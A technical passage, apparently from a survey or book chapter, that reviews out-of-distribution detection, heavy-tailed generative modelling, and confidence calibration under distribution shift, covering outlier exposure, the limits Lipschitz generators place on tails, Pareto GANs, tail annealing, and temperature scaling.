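If the model's error lies outside the training data, one can correct it there directly. Outlier exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, adds a large set of unrelated examples to training, with a penalty for confidence on them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{familiar}\left[\text{usual loss}\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{outliers}\left[\text{outlier loss}\right]$$

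For a classifier, the outlier loss is lowest when the model assigns equal probability to every class on outliers. For a density model, it penalizes the model unless a familiar image's log-density exceeds an outlier's by a set margin.

The table shows results for classifiers that flag inputs with a low top probability. The outliers came from huge collections of web images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested on separate foreign datasets. False alarms are the percentage of familiar images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of foreign ones.

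| Trained on | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 |

The method also works on text. Exposing a film-review classifier to sentences from Wikipedia raised its AUROC from 61.6% to 89.3%. The method can also help detect inputs quite different from the outliers used in training. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers learned to flag emojis.

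The variety of the outliers used in training matters a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting anything else. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) had already shown in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* that training with a single foreign dataset can help detect some kinds of outliers much more than others. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, with and without foreign examples in training.

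| Trained on | Foreign examples | Tested on | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 62.6 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 61.8 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN | 46.6 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN scenes | 40.7 | 34.8 |

A classifier of house numbers that was trained to reject a set of photographs also learned to reject other photographs. But when a classifier of photographs was trained to reject house numbers, it learned to reject only those, and it got worse at detecting the scenes.

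Lee and colleagues proposed generating the examples instead. In a two-dimensional test, 100 foreign points scattered over a wide area left the classifier overconfident near the data, but 100 points close to the data lowered its confidence everywhere else. They therefore trained a generative adversarial network to produce images that resemble the familiar data but to which the classifier gives nearly equal class probabilities. Such images should lie at the edge of the familiar distribution. Segonne and colleagues later used pseudo-inputs similarly for predicted variances.

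With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of LSUN scenes detected rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 46.3% to 98.9% for an SVHN classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Lee's team tuned the method separately for each out-of-distribution test set, which a user facing unknown inputs couldn't do. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) found that, even in two dimensions and after much tuning, the generated points covered only part of the boundary.

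Training on foreign examples also affects density models. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the density of CIFAR-10 and lower that of celebrity faces, and it separated the two cleanly. But house numbers still had about the same density as CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues used varied web images as the outliers for a PixelCNN, CIFAR-10 had a higher density than all the other test datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the density of foreign images in PixelCNN++ did not worsen its likelihood on familiar ones. This is some of the best evidence for their view, because it means equally accurate models without the error exist and ordinary training fails to find them.

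### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that any of these repairs fixes the underlying problem. A classifier of cats and dogs learns whatever features separate cats from dogs. An airplane may share those features with one class, and the classifier can then label it confidently, because its confidence reflects only which label fits best and not whether any label fits. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, a detector based on distances between its features reached an AUROC of only 54% on dogs, because the training did not require the classifier to learn how dogs differ from cats.

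The same objection applies to uncertainty about a network's weights. With unlimited in-distribution data, plausible weight settings would give the same output, but out-of-distribution inputs would still exist.

In tests on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar objects, where a user would want a correct label instead of a warning. The AUROC doesn't measure this loss. Adding an "other" class didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.

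For generative models, their argument starts from Bayes' rule. The odds that an input is foreign are proportional to $p(x|\text{foreign})/p(x)$, and a model of familiar data gives only the denominator. Suppose familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0, foreign ones a Gaussian with mean 2, and both have variance 1. Scoring inputs by the exact familiar density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it treats $-2$ and 2 as equally suspicious. A Gaussian model centred far to the left fits the familiar data very badly, but it scores 92.1% because it ranks smaller values as more familiar.

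Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to a classifier's features for ImageNet, then deliberately made its covariances less accurate, and detection improved at every step. Among RealNVP models trained on faces, a better likelihood didn't reliably mean better detection of CIFAR-10 images. These results count against the idea that more accurate density models will solve the problem. They count less against the view of Zhang and colleagues, whose example with a million images shows that a model can have a nearly perfect likelihood and still make the error that matters.

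### Whether the distributions share support

The Gaussian example works because the two distributions overlap everywhere. If they didn't overlap at all, the familiar density would be zero for every foreign input, and the missing numerator wouldn't matter. The disagreement between Zhang and colleagues and those who consider density the wrong measure is about whether the supports overlap. If they do, even a perfect model could rank foreign images above familiar ones, but if the supports are disjoint, density is a perfect detector and the models have learned it badly.

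Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption can't be tested on real datasets. The 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 are not enough to determine which images the underlying distribution could produce. A trained flow can't be used to determine this either, because a flow that starts from Gaussian noise gives every possible image positive density.

An experiment on artificial data could show whether model error alone can cause the paradox. Zhang and colleagues came close when they treated one Glow as the truth for another, but a Glow's support includes every image. A program that draws animals and vehicles from a fixed stock of shapes, with limited noise on each pixel, would have a known support that excludes house numbers. Researchers could train flows on increasingly large samples of these drawings. If the flows still gave house numbers higher density, error would be a sufficient explanation,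 and the trend across sample sizes would show whether more data removes it. If they never did, even though the drawings were as intricate as photographs, overlap would become the more likely explanation for CIFAR-10.

A second version of the program could include one house number in every thousand pictures, giving house numbers a positive density that can be calculated. A flow that had learned the density properly would score house numbers very differently in the two versions. If the scores were much the same, the flow would be measuring smoothness.

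## The view that standard generators cannot produce heavy tails

Models of photographs give images of house numbers too much density, but a generator can also wrongly give extreme values almost no probability. Some researchers blame the generator's design. A standard generator turns simple noise into data with a function of limited steepness, so the noise determines how fast the probability of large outputs falls, whatever the training data contain. On this view, more data or longer training won't help, and the remedy is to change the noise or the scale on which the model works.

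In a heavy tail, the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. The most important kind is a power law, $P(X > x) \approx c\,x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail, and the mean is infinite when the index is 1 or below. If flood losses follow $P(X > x) = 1/x^2$ for $x \geq 1$, the chance of a loss above 100 is one in 10,000, and the chance of a loss above 200 is one in 40,000. Under a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 10, those chances are about $10^{-23}$ and $10^{-89}$.

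### Why limited steepness keeps tails light

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if some constant $L$ limits its steepness everywhere:

$$|f(z_1) - f(z_2)| \leq L\,\|z_1 - z_2\|$$

A ReLU network $f$ is Lipschitz because it consists of finitely many linear pieces, and its Lipschitz constant $L$ is the slope of the steepest one. If the noise never exceeds length $c$, the output stays within $Lc$ of $f(0)$, so bounded noise gives bounded output. With a single Gaussian noise value and $L = 10$, an output 100 away from $f(0)$ needs noise of magnitude at least 10, which again has probability about $10^{-23}$.

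Real generators use many noise values, whose combined length is often large. This doesn't rescue the tails. Oriol and Miot (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, apply the Gaussian concentration theorem, which in its standard form gives

$$P\left(|f(Z) - \mathbb{E}f(Z)| \geq x\right) \leq 2e^{-x^2/(2L^2)}$$

The bound does not depend on the number of noise values. For $L = 10$ and $x = 100$, it is about $4 \times 10^{-22}$.

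Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) proved in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* that a Lipschitz flow that starts from light-tailed noise has light-tailed output. The coupling layers of Glow and RealNVP can in principle produce heavy tails, because they multiply by an exponential that can grow without limit. But Jaini and colleagues found that the unbounded multiplier made training unstable on heavy-tailed data, and that practical versions therefore bound it.

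*Pareto GAN* (Huster, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) applies the geometry behind Hein's result on classifiers to GANs with ReLU networks. When the noise is far enough from the origin, the network is linear, so it only scales and shifts the Gaussian noise, and an unbounded output has a Gaussian tail. Some practitioners train on the logarithms of the data and exponentiate the output, which gives a lognormal tail that is heavy but still thinner than any power law.

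*A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (Lafon, Naveau and Fablet, 2023) extended the proof to the standard VAE, whose output is $\mu(z) + \sigma(z)\varepsilon$, where $z$ and $\varepsilon$ are both Gaussian. If piecewise linear networks compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the fastest-growing term is a product of two Gaussians, whose tail falls roughly exponentially. Many VAEs predict $\log\sigma^2$ instead, which the proof doesn't cover, but exponentiating a linear function of $z$ still gives only a lognormal-type tail. This limit is separate from the underestimated decoder variance described earlier and would remain even if training fitted the variance perfectly.

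### Fitting the data and failing beyond them

These theorems describe the limit of very large values, so a Lipschitz generator can still copy a heavy tail as far as the data reach. In the flood-loss example, a generator that turns one Gaussian number $z$ into a loss must map 3.72 to 100 to match the distribution exactly, because $z$ exceeds 3.72 as often as a loss exceeds 100, once in 10,000 draws. It must likewise map 4.75 to 1,000 and 5.61 to 10,000. Its average slope must therefore be about 870 between losses of 100 and 1,000, and about 10,500 between 1,000 and 10,000.

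The largest of 10,000 training losses will typically be around 100, where the correct slope is about 200. If the network continues in a straight line from there, it reaches 1,000 only at $z = 8.2$, so it gives losses above 1,000 a probability of $10^{-16}$ instead of $10^{-6}$. A test set of the same size would probably not reveal the error.

Huster and colleagues trained GANs on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have a tail index of 1. With uniform noise, the GAN roughly reproduced the two peaks, but every sample fell between −15 and 15. A single standard Cauchy distribution puts about 4% of its values outside that range. Gaussian noise gave tails that fell far too fast. Exponentiating the output helped but still produced too few extreme values.

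Jaini and colleagues trained a RealNVP on samples from a two-dimensional Student's t-distribution with a tail index of 2. They measured tails with a coefficient that estimates $1/\alpha$, so higher means heavier. It was 0.81 for the target, 0.15 for the Gaussian noise and 0.15 for the trained flow. Stacking more layers made no difference. The flow's average log-density on test data was only 0.13 below that of the true distribution, so the training objective gave little sign of the failure. (The exact values of $1/\alpha$ are 0.5 for the target and 0 for the noise, which shows how rough such estimates are.)

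### Heavy-tailed noise

Since a ReLU network passes on the tail of its noise, the most direct remedy is heavier noise. The Pareto GAN draws a uniform number $U$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$Z = \alpha\left(U^{-1/\alpha} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a draw of $U = 0.5$ gives a noise value of 1, and a draw of 0.0001 gives 9,999. Huster and colleagues proved that the network's output has the same tail index as this noise unless the network bounds the output. When variables have different tails, they start from noise with index 1 and raise the absolute value of each output to a power specific to that variable. Squaring, for example, halves the index.

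The loss has to change too. If the mean is infinite, the usual distances between the real and generated distributions are also infinite and give training no stable direction. To avoid this, Huster and colleagues took a root of the distance between samples. With a square root, two values 10,000 apart count as 100 apart. In a test with 1,000 variables, a Pareto GAN, which uses heavy-tailed noise, had an average tail error of 197 with the usual distance, worse than the 132 of an ordinary GAN with Gaussian noise. Using the root lowered the Pareto GAN's error to 28.

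The method also worked on real data when less than a tenth of the data was used for training. For the time between keystrokes, the tail error was 59.5 with Gaussian noise, 41.0 with exponentiated output and 21.1 with Pareto noise. For daily views of Wikipedia articles, the corresponding errors were 8.6, 9.5 and 4.5.

Jaini and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise in flows with a Student's t-distribution and learned its degrees of freedom during training. In their experiment, the tail coefficient rose from 0.15 to 0.80, close to the target's 0.81.

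Oriol and Miot warn that GANs with heavy-tailed noise are hard to train and numerically unstable. *Robust training of implicit generative models for multivariate and heavy-tailed distributions* (de Frutos, Vázquez et al., 2024) keeps the Pareto noise but drops the adversarial training. Its method draws $K$ samples from the model and counts how many fall below a real data point. If the model is right, every count from 0 to $K$ is equally likely. With $K = 9$, too many real points would fall above all nine samples if the model had thin tails. The count is the same whether a real value is slightly above all the samples or a hundred times larger, so the loss ignores the size of outliers, which is partly why it is stable.

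### Estimating the tail index

Someone still has to choose $\alpha$. Hill's estimator uses the $k$ largest observations, $x_{(1)} \geq x_{(2)} \geq \dots$, and compares each with the next one down:

$$\hat\alpha = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}\right]^{-1}$$

A single observation can determine whether the estimated tail index implies a finite mean. If the four largest values are 40, 20, 15 and 10, then $k = 3$ gives an index of 1.21, and the mean is finite. If the largest value were 80 instead, the index would be 0.94, which implies an infinite mean.

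The most serious practical objection to heavy-tailed generators is that the tail index is hard to estimate. The estimate depends on $k$, the number of largest values used in the fit. A larger $k$ uses more data but includes ordinary values that don't follow the power law. Lafon and colleagues drew 250 training values from a distribution with a true index of 1.5 and estimated the index by maximum likelihood. Fitting the top 20% of the values gave 1.28, and fitting the top 10% gave 1.67. For an exact power law, a value above the threshold is six times as likely to be more than 100 times the threshold if the index is 1.28 than if it is 1.67. Even with 1,000 values, a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every $k$, had no stable stretch from which to read the index.

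A sixfold error is far smaller than the ten-billion-fold error of the straight-line generator above, but users should still treat the probability of an unprecedented event as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Separating size from direction

Heavy-tailed noise creates a new problem by limiting how several variables can be extreme together. With power-law noise, a huge output almost always comes from one huge noise value. The network is linear at such large values, so each noise value pushes the output in a fixed direction. Lafon and colleagues proved that the extremes of such a generator concentrate along at most one direction for each noise value. In a model of a river, the largest generated floods would therefore have only a few possible patterns across the gauging stations.

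Their own method splits each observation into its total size $R$ and the shares $\Theta$ that the variables contribute to it:

1. A first VAE draws the size. Its hidden code has a power-law tail with index $\alpha$, and its decoder multiplies the code, in effect, by a factor with a lighter tail. The product keeps the index $\alpha$, which training can learn.
2. A second VAE draws the shares, given the size. The size enters only as $1/(1+R)$, so the pattern of shares settles down as $R$ grows.
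3. Multiplying the two gives the sample.

Lafon and colleagues tested this on 50 years of flow data from five stations on the Danube, using 730 days for training and 17,486 for testing. The table gives the percentage of days on which flow at several stations exceeded each station's 99th percentile.

| Stations above the 99th percentile | Training data | Test data | Standard VAE | Pareto GAN | Size-and-shares VAE |
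|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 0 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| First four | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| All five | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

No such day occurred in training, and the standard VAE almost never produced one. In every repetition, the Pareto GAN gave the same figure for three stations as for four, which fits the theorem about fixed directions. The new VAE came closest but produced the first two events half as often as they occurred. The test is also small, because the 0.25% amounts to about 44 days and neighbouring days may belong to the same flood.

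### Tail annealing for flow matching

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion. It joins each data point $x_0$ to a random noise point $x_1$ by a line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and a network learns the average velocity along these lines. To generate a sample, one starts from noise and follows the velocities back to $t = 0$. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, changes only the scale of the data:

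1. Compute Hill's estimate for each variable and select those with an index below 4.
2. Replace each value $x$ of the selected variables with $\mathrm{sign}(x)\log(1+|x|)$.
3. Train an ordinary flow-matching model on the result.
4. Generate samples and reverse the transformation.

The logarithm turns a power law into an exponential tail. For example, 100 becomes 4.6 and 10,000 becomes 9.2. Hill's estimate is used only as a yes-or-no test, so its errors matter only near the threshold, but real data can fall there. The Danube model of Lafon and colleagues learned an index of 4.5 for total flow, while an earlier study had estimated 3.5 for the summer months.

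The name comes from the effect on the original scale. Moving from data towards noise raises $x_0$ to the power $1-t$, which changes its tail index from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/(1-t)$. The tail therefore gets steadily lighter, and an index of 2 becomes 4 halfway along.

Pachebat is only partly right that the method avoids the Lipschitz limit because the exponential lies outside the network. The sampler takes 100 small Lipschitz steps from Gaussian noise, so its output has a Gaussian kind of tail on the log scale. Exponentiating that output gives at most a lognormal kind of tail, not a power law, as Huster and colleagues showed for GANs.

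The difference may matter little in practice. For the flood losses, the correct slope on the log scale is about 2 at a loss of 100 and rises slowly after that. A generator that extrapolates linearly from there assigns losses above 1,000 a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half the true value. On the original scale, linear extrapolation gave a probability of $10^{-16}$.

Pachebat compared the method with three specialised flows on artificial data in which 70% of the variables had power-law tails. With an index of 1.5 and 100 variables, the method failed badly in 2% of runs, while the other flows did so in 46% to 59%. With ten variables, it failed in 14% of runs, more often than a flow with Student's t noise (8%). With 50 or 100 variables, it also reproduced joint extremes slightly less well than flows with a tail-shaping output layer.

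### Quantities with an upper limit

Heavy tails aren't always appropriate, because many quantities, such as the flow from a river basin or the brightness of a pixel, must have a finite maximum. Extreme value theory also allows for tails that end at such a maximum. For these quantities, a power law gives some probability to impossible values and may overstate how likely extremes below the limit are.

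Any bound on a standard generator's output comes from its weights and noise, so the existence of a physical limit doesn't justify using one. The cutoff at 15, for example, had nothing to do with the Cauchy distribution. If the physical limit is far above any level that matters to a planner, a power law can describe everything below it well. If the limit is close to those levels, the model should include it. A short record is often not enough to tell which case applies, so the choice of tail has to rest partly on physics.

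### Weather models tested on withheld storms

The best-known test of extrapolation in weather forecasting used FourCastNet, which is not a generative model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained it on weather from 1979 to 2015 with all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed, then tested it on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Its accuracy on global weather hardly changed, but it couldn't accurately forecast these storms. Its forecasts were more promising when the training data included strong storms from another region.

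The model introduced in *FourCastNet* (2022) computes one forecast from the current state of the atmosphere and has no noise input. Its failure therefore shows that a network can extrapolate badly from weak storms to strong ones, but it is not evidence about the effects of light-tailed noise.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on StormGen, a diffusion model that takes the first hours of a storm over southeast Texas and generates the rest. They removed the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 versions of each from its opening rainfall. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically as storms became more severe.

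StormGen erred by forecasting too much rain. Given one hour of data from Harvey, its median forecast for two watersheds north of downtown Houston was 268 mm over the next day, compared with 168 mm in the reference record. A diffusion model can therefore go well beyond its training storms, which counts against any broad claim that standard generators can't produce unprecedented events. The result doesn't contradict the theorems, because the withheld storms were only moderately more extreme than the rest.

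It also does not show that StormGen gives extremes the right probability. The researchers had the model generate extreme storms specifically, so it did not have to determine how often they occur. Tsao and colleagues say its frequencies need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate risk.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports encouraging results for probabilistic weather models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational AI models outperformed a leading physics-based ensemble, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. The study evaluated existing models without withholding strong storms from their training, so it tests forecasting skill more than extrapolation.

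Observational records are far too short to check how often unprecedented events occur. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) therefore uses a simulated climate, training a GAN on 36 years and keeping another 660 years for comparison, long enough to contain six or seven once-a-century events at any one place.

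## Whether temperature scaling and tempering hold on unfamiliar inputs

Changing a model's architecture, noise or training objective takes a lot of computation, so many practitioners instead rescale the trained model's confidence to match results on held-out data. They usually do this with temperature scaling for classifiers, and often with tempering for generative models, which raises a density to a power to make it flatter or sharper. Both methods can work very well on familiar data, but they usually fail on unfamiliar data because the errors in the model's confidence are different there.

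### One constant for every prediction

Guo and colleagues start with a trained classifier and freeze its weights. They run it on a labelled validation set and save the raw score $z_k$ that it gives each class $k$. They then search for the single temperature $T$ that minimises the average negative log-probability of the correct labels, where

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Dividing every score by the temperature leaves their order unchanged, so the classifier's labels and accuracy don't change. Searching for the temperature takes a fraction of a second.

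Temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, which recombines the scores of all 100 classes using about 10,000 constants, overfitted the validation set and raised the ECE to 25.5%. On familiar data, most of the overconfidence therefore seems to come from scores that are too large by a common factor.

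Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 5, 2 and 0. Its confidence in the first class is 95% at $T = 1$ and 77% at $T = 2$. If 77% of such predictions are right, 2 is the correct temperature. An input far from the training data might get scores a hundred times larger: 500, 200 and 0. At $T = 2$, the confidence is then within about $10^{-65}$ of 100%. A temperature of 200 would bring it down to 77%, but would also lower the confidence on the original input to 34%, barely above chance. Far from the data, the scores of a ReLU network grow in proportion to distance, so no single temperature can correct its confidence there.

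A milder shift can instead change which temperature is right. Suppose fog lowers the accuracy of the same predictions from 77% to 50% but leaves the scores at 5, 2 and 0. The right temperature is now about 5.6, but we can't learn that from a validation set of clear pictures.

The usual procedure also assumes that every input has exactly one right label. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used datasets in which dozens of people had labelled each item, and compared the usual temperature with one fitted to the spread of human answers. The temperature fitted to human answers was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high as the usual one across all nine tests. The largest ratios came from judging whether one sentence follows from another. Part of that difference may be due to ordinary distribution shift, because the test sentences came from a collection known for its ambiguity.

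### Classifiers on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well a fitted temperature calibrates a model as inputs drift away from the training data. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online ads and simulated drift by replacing some of its categorical inputs with random ones. The table gives the ECE. A quarter of the shifted test sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

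| Data | Measure | No correction | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
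| Ad clicks | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still helped on distorted images, but less as calibration got worse. On CIFAR-10 it removed about 60% of the calibration error at the median and less than 40% at the upper quartile. On ImageNet it removed only a fifth at the upper quartile, while the ensemble removed two thirds. An ensemble has an advantage because its members tend to disagree more on stranger images, which lowers its confidence, whereas the temperature stays at the value fitted on clean images. The advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated on strongly distorted images, and an ensemble of five gave most of the benefit.

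For ad clicks, temperature scaling made calibration worse. The ensemble didn't improve the expected calibration error there either, but it had a better Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities).

Ensembles also leave much of the problem unsolved. Ovadia and colleagues tested a classifier on DNA from the ten classes of bacteria it was trained on, mixed with DNA from 60 other classes. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

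### When the correction makes things worse

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, show that temperature scaling can push confidence in the wrong direction on corrupted images. Several recent image classifiers are underconfident on familiar images, so temperature scaling raises their confidence, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, so the uncorrected models became better calibrated as the images got worse. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that had offset the loss of accuracy. At the two highest levels of corruption, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. Three more flexible methods also did worse at those levels than no correction.

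Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, and the correction adds nine points to its confidence to match its accuracy. If corruption then lowers accuracy to 70% and the uncorrected confidence to 68%, the uncorrected model is two points underconfident. If the correction still adds nine points, the corrected model is seven points overconfident.

Under other shifts, temperature scaling has almost no effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures for satellite image classifiers on clean images, then added clouds. Under moderate cloud, the ECE of one group of models was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

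Artificial distortions may not represent the changes that occur in practice. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new mammography scanner or a different way of staining tissue. For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data helped most, and it helped with every correction method they tried, including plain temperature scaling. This is a small version of outlier exposure, which trains a whole network on unrelated examples.

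The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar images, as one would expect if a single constant has to work for both kinds of input. Ensembles again did well, especially when the researchers calibrated each network before averaging rather than calibrating the average. Adding textures to the calibration data worsened this trade-off for ensembles, perhaps because disagreement between the networks already lowers confidence on unfamiliar images.

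### Corrections that respond to the input

If the right temperature differs between inputs, the correction should differ too. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) achieve this indirectly by putting a single temperature inside Monte Carlo dropout. They divide the scores from each of the $N$ random passes by $T$ and only then average the probabilities:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{f_i(x)}{T}\right)$$

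Here $f_i(x)$ is the set of scores from pass $i$. If every pass gives two classes the scores 5 and 0, confidence is 99% at $T = 1$ and 92% at $T = 2$. If half the passes give 5 and 0 and the other half give 0 and 5, confidence is 50% at any temperature. Disagreement between passes therefore lowers confidence even though the temperature is the same for all inputs.

Laves and colleagues report that scaling greatly improved calibration and made foreign images easier to detect. Their main measure of calibration is questionable because it compares two numbers that shouldn't match: the error rate and the entropy of the predicted probabilities, rescaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all classes are equally likely. For example, a two-class classifier that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its rescaled entropy is 0.47 and its error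 rate is 0.10, so this measure gives it a calibration error of 0.37.

With one network and two classes, ordinary temperature scaling can't improve detection. Dividing the scores by a constant never changes which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. Averaging over several passes can change that order.

Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, compute a separate temperature for each input with the help of a VAE:

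1. The classifier turns the image into its internal features.
2. A small VAE, trained on such features, encodes them as a hidden code. It has a separate Gaussian prior for each class, so the codes of each class form their own cluster.
3. The log-density of the code under each of these Gaussians goes into a small network, which outputs the temperature.

Joy and colleagues train the VAE and the small network on held-out data. A lower temperature reduces the loss when the classifier's label is right, and a higher one reduces it when the label is wrong. The classifier labels nearly all of its training data correctly, so a network trained on that data would learn to be confident everywhere. In plots of the codes, wrong predictions tended to lie far from the centre of their cluster, so low density is a useful warning. Joy and colleagues report a lower ECE on both familiar and shifted images.

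In principle, this method could handle scores that grow with distance. The log-density of a Gaussian falls with the square of distance, so a temperature based on it could grow faster than the scores. But the small network learns only from held-out familiar images, so its output for a very low density is also an extrapolation. If it outputs a temperature below 1, the correction makes an overconfident prediction even more confident. The method also can't help with an unfamiliar image whose code falls in the middle of a familiar cluster.

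Independent tests of similar ideas have been less encouraging. Roschewitz and colleagues tested two methods designed for shifted data, one that adjusts the temperature by an image's distance from its nearest neighbours in feature space and another that uses the overall size of the image's scores. Neither was reliably much better than simpler corrections. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that, in networks that analyse graphs such as citation networks, learning a separate temperature for each node fails under shift for the same reason as using a single one, because the temperatures are still fitted on familiar data.

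### A temperature inside the VAE

Many practitioners multiply the KL term of a VAE's objective by a constant $\beta$. With a Gaussian decoder whose variance is fixed at 1, the loss for an image $x$ and a code $z$ is then, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-\mu(z)\|^2 + \beta\,D_{KL}$$

Dividing a loss by a positive number doesn't change which weights minimise it, so training on the loss above is equivalent to training on

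$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\|x-\mu(z)\|^2 + D_{KL}$$

An ordinary VAE with a fixed decoder variance $\sigma^2$ has the same loss with $\sigma^2$ in place of $\beta$, so choosing $\beta$ amounts to setting $\sigma^2 = \beta$. Choosing $\beta$ is also a form of tempering, because raising a Gaussian density to the power $1/\beta$ and rescaling it multiplies its variance by $\beta$. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2021) make the same connection in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* but write $\sigma^2 = \beta/2$, which would be correct if the squared error had no factor of ½.

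Tuning $\beta$ until the pictures look good therefore also sets how certain the model is about each pixel. The decoder's standard deviation is 0.1 when $\beta = 0.01$ and 1 when $\beta = 1$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 1 is as large as their whole range.

Instead of tuning the variance, Rybkin and colleagues set it to the mean squared reconstruction error, which is the best value for a single shared variance. They compute it from the current batch at each training step and keep a running average for later use. The table compares several ways of setting the variance for house-number images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. Lower is better in both columns.

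| Decoder variance | Upper bound on negative log-density | FID |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.001$ | 21 | 44.54 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | −3,186 | 27.93 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | −1,223 | 28.30 |
| Computed from the reconstruction error | −3,333 | 27.25 |
| Learned by gradient descent, shared by all pixels | −3,349 | 22.25 |
| Learned by gradient descent, separate for each pixel | −3,592 | 114.70 |

The computed variance required no search and slightly outperformed the best hand-picked $\beta$. On celebrity faces, it also achieved a clearly better density than a shared variance learned by gradient descent (−8,446 against −6,374). A separate variance for each pixel gave house numbers the highest density, but the generated images were much worse. Rybkin and colleagues suspect that such a model fits the few pixels it can predict very closely at the expense of the rest of the image.

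Because all images share this variance, it still doesn't widen for an unfamiliar image that the decoder reconstructs badly. Rybkin and colleagues also tried computing a separate variance from each image's own reconstruction error. This variance would widen for a badly reconstructed image, so it can flag an unfamiliar input. But computing it requires the true image, so a user can't use it to judge how uncertain to be about a picture that the model has just generated.

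### Tempered posteriors and low sampling temperatures

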